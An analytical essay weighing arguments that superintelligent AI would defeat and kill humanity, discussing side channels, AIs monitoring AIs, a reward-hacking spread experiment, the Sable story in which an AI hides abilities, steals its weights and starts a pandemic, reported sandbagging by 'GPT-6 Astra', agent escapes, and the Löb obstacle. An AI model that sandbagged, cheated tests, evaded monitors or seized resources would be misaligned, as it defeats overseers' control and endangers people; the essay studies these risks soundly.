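Alexander clearly has the better argument about whether AIs will keep improving. But a correlation between abilities doesn't show that an AI far ahead of humans at one thing is equally far ahead at everything else. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a possible world where AIs solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The correlation also doesn't show how much power an AI gets from being smarter. Pinker's point about observation and experiment,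 which is the better half of his argument, is relevant to that question.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scoring of the exchange in Rand's voice. Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Alexander's figures are frightening but well short of the strong claim, so he can defend the idea of general intelligence against Pinker and still think that humanity will probably survive.

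### Routes that nobody guards

Advocates of the strong claim don't usually expect to foresee how humanity would lose. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a smarter opponent will find ways to win that the defenders never thought to guard against.

An encryption method can be mathematically sound and still leak its key through the time a chip takes to do a calculation or the electricity it uses. Security researchers call these routes side channels. *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* calls the general assumption "Reality is Full of Side-channels" and uses it to explain why a defensive AI that specialises in stopping nanotechnology would not save humanity. The superintelligence might hack the defensive AI and turn that AI's weapons on the people it was supposed to protect. On this view, power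 that depends on a privileged position, such as holding the keys to a data centre, is fragile.

The AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 are some evidence for this, since they found ways out that nobody had meant to leave open. But people had built those environments quickly for other purposes, and the people involved found out about the escapes. The certainty that a grandmaster will beat a beginner also depends on both starting with the same pieces. A strong chess program can give up its queen and still beat most players, but with only a king and a few pawns it would lose to almost anyone. An AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity has. How much intelligence makes up for that is an empirical question, and no human has ever faced an opponent as much smarter than us as a superintelligence would be.

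Kraus lists ways to reduce the number of routes an AI could take. AI companies could make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast models could constantly check a powerful AI's memory and messages for signs of malice. None of these measures would be perfect, but until an AI planning a takeover is too strong to stop, it has to get past every defence on its route without raising an alarm. A failed attempt could lead people to shut it down.

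History also gives some reason to doubt that better technology would lead to world domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few of them at first and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might have fewer scruples, and it might use its first advantage to get a much bigger one before anyone caught up, which would be easier after a hard takeoff.

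### Whether many AIs would check one another

Kraus points out that by the time a misaligned superintelligence emerges, there could already be billions of other highly capable AI agents, many of them working for people who do not want anyone to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity would not know how to steer any of these agents, so the agents could make a deal among themselves that leaves people out.

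An experiment in November 2026 bears on how AIs influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade them to rig their code to pass. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. Some agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, with a label on each entry showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

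| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

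This is a problem for plans that rely on AIs to supervise one another. Suppose ten AIs watch a powerful one, and each has a 10% chance of letting it steal the powerful AI's weights. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they all fail for the same reason. Vaid's agents had the same instructions and often the same weights, and a single accepted cheat could change most of their behaviour at once.

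But copying a shortcut is a long way from conspiring. Each agent cheated to pass its own test. The agents didn't have to keep a secret, give anything up for a shared plan, or trust one another to carry it out later. Other results point away from a lasting alliance:

- When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it was hardly more likely to cheat because the predecessor had seen a cheat (39%, against 32%).
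- In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.
- With one cheat in view and no label on it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest teammate the number fell to 12, and after two warnings it fell to 2. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, but another team, whose work Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Such differences make a mixed group of AIs less likely to fail all at once than thousands of copies of one model. The experiment makes it easier to believe that many AIs could go wrong together, but it provides little evidence about whether they would then join forces against humans.

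### From defeat to extinction

Suppose an AI defeats humanity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which people might survive in comfort. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because humans live all over the world in very different conditions and some may adapt after a disaster. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of the 8.3 billion people alive today would leave 8.3 million. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to hunt them down or make the planet uninhabitable.

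In a passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, an AI spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps for about three months, until it finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment. It then kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt the survivors.

Yudkowsky more often expects people to die as a side effect. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes his comparison with builders who have nothing against ants but put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be. The comparison explains why indifference can kill, but it is a poor model of extinction, because ants have survived the building of a great many skyscrapers. To kill every human as a side effect, an AI would have to take over nearly all of the Earth's surface or change conditions everywhere.

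A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone if its industry kept growing. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If an AI's machines gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs, the surface would warm by roughly 50°C. An AI that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year would reach that level in under thirteen years. Nothing in physics obviously rules this out, but the scenario depends on two earlier claims: that the AI has a goal that more and more energy would keep serving, and that nobody is left who can stop it.

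In a 2023 essay, Soares gave several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. Living things contain energy it could use, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a real rival. Killing them would prevent this. Taking away their advanced chips would too, but Soares thought an indifferent AI would have no reason to choose the gentler method.

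A common reply is that the AI might care about people at least a little. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that controlled the solar system could leave people their share and give up almost nothing. Even very slight concern for them might be enough. Paul Christiano has argued that trained AIs may well have this much concern, since they learn from people, many of whom care a little about weaker creatures. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, so he thought most people would survive a takeover about half the time.

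Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that people do not get things just because someone else could easily give them. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and Arnault would not send $77 to a stranger who asked for it. That is true, but he would presumably pay $77 to save eight billion lives. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people just because it easily could, but it does not answer Christiano's argument that the AI might care a little.

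Soares replies to Christiano that caring slightly about humans, in the way that would keep them alive and well, is itself a narrow target. An AI might have some faint preference that involves humans and satisfy it better with something else. People liked certain traits in wolves, for example, and over thousands of years bred them into dogs such as pugs. This is the fragility of value argument on a much smaller scale, and it has the same weakness when applied to AIs that learned from human writing. If their concern for people were distorted, people might survive as something like pets, which would be a terrible loss of control but not extinction.

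An AI that already had the rest of the solar system would give up little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, but its first factories would have to be on Earth. During those early years, humans would compete with it for land and energy and might still be able to fight back, so sparing them would be a much greater sacrifice. A very slight concern for humans might not be enough to protect them during that period.

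Trade could also give an AI a reason to keep people alive. Katja Grace argued in 2023 that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, if anyone could explain what was wanted, and an AI could explain what it wanted to humans. Economists also point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does what it is relatively best at.

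This shows that trading beats leaving each other alone, but the AI could also take people's resources. If a person's work is worth one unit to it, and the land and energy that keep the person alive could yield five, it would do better to take the land and energy. Soares pointed to what happened to horses after people invented the car. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, though horses did not die out, largely because people like them. Trade probably protects humans only while they do something that the AI can't do itself with fewer resources, and after that their survival would depend on whether the AI cares about them.

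According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's default outcome is that humans lose control of superhuman AI. Advocates of the extinction claim have better reasons to expect this loss of control than extinction, because whether an AI in control would kill everyone depends on details of its goals that nobody knows.

### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

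Yudkowsky and Soares combine all these steps in a story about an AI called Sable. Galvanic, the company that has just trained Sable, runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and a person would need about 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as it has during the run. As its way of thinking changes, a safeguard that worked on earlier models fails to go off.

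AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes a turning point in the story where Sable, an AI, could prove the Riemann hypothesis but does not, because that would attract too much attention. Instead, it solves some easier problems in a way designed to shape its own further training. Later it steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

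On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that AI might help to prove it in 2050. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by 21 November, and no AI takeover has been reported since.

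Yudkowsky and Soares call this part of the book "One Extinction Scenario" and offer it as an illustration. The proof therefore does not refute it, since an AI could behave differently from Sable and still be dangerous. Two weeks without a takeover is also very little time, and the world in the story would look normal at this stage because Sable hides what it can do. Secret underperformance is no longer far-fetched, now that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra holding back on safety research.

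The real system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could do what Sable could do in mathematics, and it published the result. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the proof to patient and judicious prompting of an unreleased model, which is quite different from leaving an AI alone overnight. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a timeline of advances leading up to it, from 6 October to 16 November. Evidently, an AI can prove the hypothesis without having everything else that Sable has, such as a secret long-term aim and the skill to outwit everyone around it. Readers who took such a proof as a sign that an AI would be capable of all this should now be less sure.

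The story's background looks less plausible too. In 2025, Kraus objected to its assumptions that Galvanic does no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful regulation of AI, and that nobody suspects an AI even during a plague that lasts for years. By the time an AI reached Sable's level in mathematics, METR had already studied Anthropic's models from inside the company, which doesn't guarantee safety but does show that people were paying attention.

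Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but shows that the process works. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. This is a reasonable warning about how fast AI is improving, but it adds nothing to the argument that a superintelligence would defeat and kill everyone.

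Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that superintelligence may now be close but thinks the Riemann proof should not make people more pessimistic. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the wider world, because such an AI might do safety research while people can still control it. A commenter replied that the AI may have nothing to find, because the only kind of alignment that exists may be a weak kind that will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to want it to.

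## Why alignment might have to succeed on the first attempt

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching it fail. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. The modest version of this argument is that some alignment failures could not be undone. The strong version is that lessons from weaker AIs will not carry over to the first AI able to take over, so the first attempt to align such an AI will fail.

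### The first critical try

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of the essay Yudkowsky published in 2022, treats the need to succeed on the "first critical try" as the main source of the danger. This is the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, Yudkowsky would expect people to find out which ideas work. With a textbook from a century in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Alignment may have simple solutions that nobody knows yet. Similarly, AI researchers built neural networks around a complicated mathematical function for decades before they found that a very simple one worked much better.

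Being able to retry makes success on a hard problem much more likely. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a team with thirty attempts will succeed at least once about 96% of the time, while a team with one attempt will probably fail. But this comparison doesn't explain why the chance of success on the first attempt should be low. People will have worked with many weaker AIs by then, and Yudkowsky has to show that this experience won't help enough.

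Yudkowsky's main reason is that developers can't train an AI on the behaviour that matters most. They can't let a superintelligence try to take over and then give it a low score. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns there also holds in dangerous ones. An AI has a real chance to overthrow its makers only once it is strong enough to win. Researchers can give a weaker AI a simulated chance, but Yudkowsky expects any good behaviour they train this way to break down in a superintelligence.

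Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems will appear too late. At some point, AIs will start to deceive their developers about how aligned they are. Not knowing when, he guesses that this will happen about halfway through the sequence of problems, so around half of the others will appear only after AIs have begun to hide things. GPT-6 Astra's secret underperformance suggests that deception comes early, while AIs are still too weak to take over. If so, developers can study it safely, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning more than half of the problems are still to come.

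### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) illustrates the same worry with an imaginary company called OpenMind. The company trains an AI in video games and simulations, where it follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering, probably without special training in them. Its good behaviour does not carry over to these new areas, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceiving people when that is useful.

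Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". It does not have to involve self-improvement, since humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains. He also denies thinking that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He considers it a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on in the right way.

He expects abilities to generalise better than goals because many different tasks teach the same clear thinking. An AI with a false belief about the world will make bad predictions, and training will correct it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that leads to good behaviour in every training example and bad behaviour elsewhere. Clear thinking may also undermine restraints placed on the AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The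 system might learn the exception, but he expects the exception to break down on new problems.

This asymmetry has some merit, because developers can correct a bad goal only if they notice its effects. But the comparison with arithmetic holds only if resisting shutdown follows from clear thinking as surely as 444 follows from addition. In the shutdown tests, a sentence or two of explanation stopped several leading models from resisting. Good behaviour has also carried over to new conditions. For example, training GPT-3 to follow instructions worked even in languages that the training rarely covered.

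*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People can correct an AI as it reaches new conditions if they check its work closely, but not if it works alone. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He wrote that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and he admitted that people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late. He said that a better understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say which levels. AIs have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics without their alignment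 suddenly collapsing. That should reassure people a little, although the prediction is about AIs that can reshape the world, which today's AIs can't do.

### Pope's explanation of human evolution

Soares's main evidence for a sudden turn is the rapid rise of humans. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes this rise to a cause that would not apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Humans preserved knowledge by passing it on through culture.

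Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture will advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no comparable untapped source of faster progress, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained millions of small ones and discarded the results. Pope therefore thinks evolution is a poor guide to how AI will develop.

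Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a historical case can still be useful evidence after someone has explained it, and asks why AIs that do AI research would not cause an acceleration like the one culture caused. Pope accepts that they might cause a fast takeoff, but he expects a smaller jump than culture's, with time for experiments along the way. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through it. He listed eight methods and eleven recent advances in capability, such as training on high-quality text more than once, and did not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods.

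None of those advances made an AI able to take over, so they are weak evidence about what would happen once an AI could. But Pope's explanation removes much of the support that evolution seemed to provide for expecting a sudden jump. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, a factor of about two, also fits his expectation so far.

### Space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to three kinds of engineering where mistakes are hard to correct. In Kraus's summary, the comparisons support different parts of the argument.

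Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. But Viking 1 landed safely on Mars in 1976, on NASA's first attempt. The comparison with space probes shows that careful tests can miss a fatal fault, not that first attempts usually fail. Still, NASA's engineers understood the physics of a landing much better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network.

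The comparison with reactors is about speed and narrow margins. If each neutron in the Chicago reactor had led to 1.01 new ones, its output would have doubled in a fraction of a second instead of every two minutes. The reaction would no longer have depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium releases late. An AI might similarly go from safe to dangerous before anyone could react, but only if it improved itself extremely quickly. Reactor engineers also learned from accidents such as Chernobyl, but people could not learn from a failed first critical try at aligning an AI.

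In computer security, a defence has to withstand an attacker who is looking for its rarest flaw. A fault that would occur by chance once in a billion uses may be found on the first day if somebody is searching for it. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's average behaviour. But the attacker in this comparison is the AI itself, so the comparison mostly shows how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence that was already hostile, and doesn't show how likely developers are to build one.

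Kraus warns that people can choose comparisons to suit either side. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from deadly explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants.

### MacAskill's chain of AIs

MacAskill thinks the comparisons with a single launch misdescribe the task. In his picture, humans first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align a slightly better one, and so on, so they don't have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. Each generation has to deal only with the next, and the AIs provide a huge amount of research labour. People could gain more time by restricting AIs they don't trust or by making deals with them. MacAskill puts the existential risk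 from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.

A chain like this could still fail. If it has ten links and each has a 95% chance of holding, all ten will hold about 60% of the time. But for the chain to have only a 5% chance of success, each link would have to fail about one time in four, with nobody able to repair an early failure. The calculation treats the links as independent, which favors MacAskill in one respect, because an AI that secretly had different goals and helped to design its successors could corrupt every later link.

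Bensinger replied that a gradual rise barely improves the odds. He compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also imagined someone who is sure that a general will never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it will eventually be large enough that a coup could succeed, and tests of the general's loyalty before then may not predict what he will do afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap "between before and after".

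Bensinger was equally doubtful that AIs could do the alignment research. He expected a slightly superhuman AI to admit that it was stumped, mislead people by mistake, visibly fail to make progress, or realise that helping was against its interests and refuse or sabotage the work. He thought an AI smart enough to solve the problem would probably be too dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

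GPT-6 Astra is a mild example of the AI on Bensinger's list that won't help. But the list leaves out an AI that makes modest, testable improvements, such as a better way to find hidden goals in a model. Such improvements might not be enough to align a superintelligence, but they could help align the next AI in the chain, and MacAskill's argument requires only that.

### Is there a sharp break?

Critics of the book think it assumes the break between safe and deadly AIs without arguing for it. Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, argues that people get only one attempt if AI makes a sudden leap, but more than one if it improves continuously, even fairly fast. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, because without a leap it is hard to see why every attempt to prevent disaster must fail. Kraus likewise found no explanation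 for the clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first AI that nobody could stop.

Bensinger's example of the general is a partial answer to them, because what an AI is able to do can change abruptly even if how it thinks does not. One more soldier may make a coup possible even if the general has not changed. But then his behaviour the day before he gains that soldier should be a good guide to his behaviour the day after, unless he was already disloyal and waiting for his chance. The argument from a gradual rise therefore works only if the AI already wants power and hides it well, or if its aims change as it gains new options. Both are possible, but a gradual rise does not make them nearly certain.

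A gradual rise in capabilities would also make waiting risky for a disloyal AI, because its developers might replace it with a model that has different goals before it became strong enough to win. It might therefore act early, despite a poor chance of success, and a failed attempt would give people the warning that Yudkowsky thinks they will never get.

Bensinger said that critics often exaggerate MIRI's view, which is that work on today's AIs is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient. One reader then asked how MacAskill could be confident that it was enough. The reader's question is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to continue building superintelligence, but it does not support the strong claim, which requires confidence that the work will fail.

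### Evidence from Anthropic's models

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such experience will remain a good guide. The report itself lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

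Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

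If proponents of the strong claims are right, Anthropic's models are safe mostly because a takeover is not yet possible. This strongly supports the modest version of the argument, since a good safety record among weak AIs is limited evidence about strong ones, but it does not show that strong AIs will be hostile.

Developers may also find it hard to tell when that time is ending. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results looked roughly in line with earlier progress, and METR thought the model probably could not yet automate research projects lasting several weeks. Even so, an AI that improves at a steady, predictable rate could pass a dangerous point without anyone being sure that it had. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled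 methods for measuring whether AIs might try to take control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model was trained to pass it.

### How OpenAI responded to failures

MacAskill's chain also depends on developers noticing failures and changing what they do. Bensinger expects companies to stumble into each new problem, find a low-effort fix and carry on until the next. OpenAI's record in 2026 partly supports both views.

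OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and strengthened its safeguards. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. As Yudkowsky would expect, the old tests had not predicted what a more persistent model would do, but the failures were survivable and OpenAI learned from them. Catching known failures on a second attempt is only modest evidence that the safeguards will catch new ones.

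The pause in August was much larger. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after one of its agents got out of a test environment and early signs suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to its research. When the company announced the pause, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It also expanded its monitoring, using about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cautions that a model's written reasoning, which such monitoring can examine, does not always reveal its real goals.

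These changes did not prevent another failure. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

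Two breaches within a few months fit Bensinger's prediction of one mishap after another. But the repairs were expensive, and OpenAI twice gave up valuable training time without waiting for a disaster. That counts against the assumption that developers will ignore every warning. It is less reassuring about failures that produce no warning, because OpenAI paused only after noticing a problem, and its monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research.

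## The remedies: proof of safety, then a halt to development

If some failures give no warning and nobody can undo them, developers can't rely on fixing AIs after they go wrong. The modest conclusion is that developers should take great care, test thoroughly and be ready to stop. The strong conclusion is that these precautions make no real difference. The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, at first thought that only a proof of safety would make a difference, but now thinks that only a worldwide halt will.

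### Specifying a goal worth proving

A proof that a Friendly AI is safe would need an exact statement to prove, covering at least that the AI's goal is good for humans and that the AI keeps this goal while it rewrites itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that keeping the goal fixed was "relatively straightforward" in theory, and that the hard part was designing a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out the human species by accident. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

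Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

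This can mean overruling what someone has decided. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave the murder out of his volition. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be cautious, needing much less agreement among people to refrain from an action than to take it. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, the young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

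Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented the idea as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine. That is an advantage, since philosophers do not agree on a theory. But LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that human values may not converge, that the scheme would be enormously hard to implement, and that Yudkowsky considered his 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as it came out. The idea is also a poor basis for a proof, because nobody has turned phrases like "the people we wished we were" into mathematics. A language model can now make a reasonable guess at what Fred would want, which no program could do in 2004, but a proof can't refer to a reasonable guess.

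### The Löb obstacle

Keeping the goal fixed was harder than Yudkowsky had expected. MIRI imagined a Friendly AI rewriting itself about a billion times. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, about a thousand would corrupt it. A 99% chance that none did would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per rewrite. Ordinary testing could not establish a figure that low, so the researchers wanted the AI to prove each new version safe before switching to it.

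In 2013 Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty with this plan. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same policy and also uses T, the AI must prove that building it is safe. It can't check all the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations the first AI did not foresee. It must instead show that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe really is safe, but T cannot prove the second claim.

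The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose T trusts itself about P, meaning that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's argument then goes like this:

1. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, we can write a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives P. So if T proves L, it proves P, and T is able to follow this reasoning itself.
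3. T trusts itself about P. Adding that to step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. But that sentence is L, so T has proved L.
5. T can check that proof too, so it proves "T proves L". With step 3, it proves P.

T has now proved that pressing the button is safe without using any facts about the button. If T could prove, for every statement, that a proof in T implies the statement is true, it could prove any action safe in the same way, and its proofs would be worthless.

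An AI can avoid the problem by building a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An AI using T<sub>100</sub> can trust a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can trust one that uses T<sub>98</sub>, but after a hundred rewrites the AI reaches T<sub>0</sub> and can't continue this way. Starting with a billion levels would allow a billion rewrites. But each version could prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the AI.

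Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the logics most commonly used to model knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that do not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and sketches some first results on when such agents would keep their properties over time. But these agents give up the certainty that made proof attractive for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times.

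The obstacle applies to AIs that require proof that their successors are safe, and the AI industry does not build such AIs. Even researchers who study self-modification rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes agents that edit their own code. The usual practice is to keep developing the versions that score best on programming problems, but the researchers found that a version's score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper lists this approach, trying changes and keeping whatever works, among the easy ways to wipe out the human species.

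### Two early critics of provable safety

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. In the text that the IEET carries, he pointed out that such a proof would be about a mathematical computer, while a real computer obeys the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He added that a proof could not rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. This shows that no proof can be absolute, but people trust bridges whose safety also depends on physics. The objection is more serious for a superintelligence, which might find and use physical effects that the proof left out.

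His second objection was that nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of friendliness into a mathematically precise goal. He called CEV "a very science-fictional and incredibly infeasible idea" and suggested some alternatives, but admitted that they had no guarantees either. This is his best objection, because even a flawless proof of safety wouldn't protect anyone if the goal it used were wrong.

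Goertzel also suspected that any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to build. Neural networks have since turned out to be partly unpredictable, as he suspected AGI would be. Their developers can read every number in a network and still be surprised by what it does.

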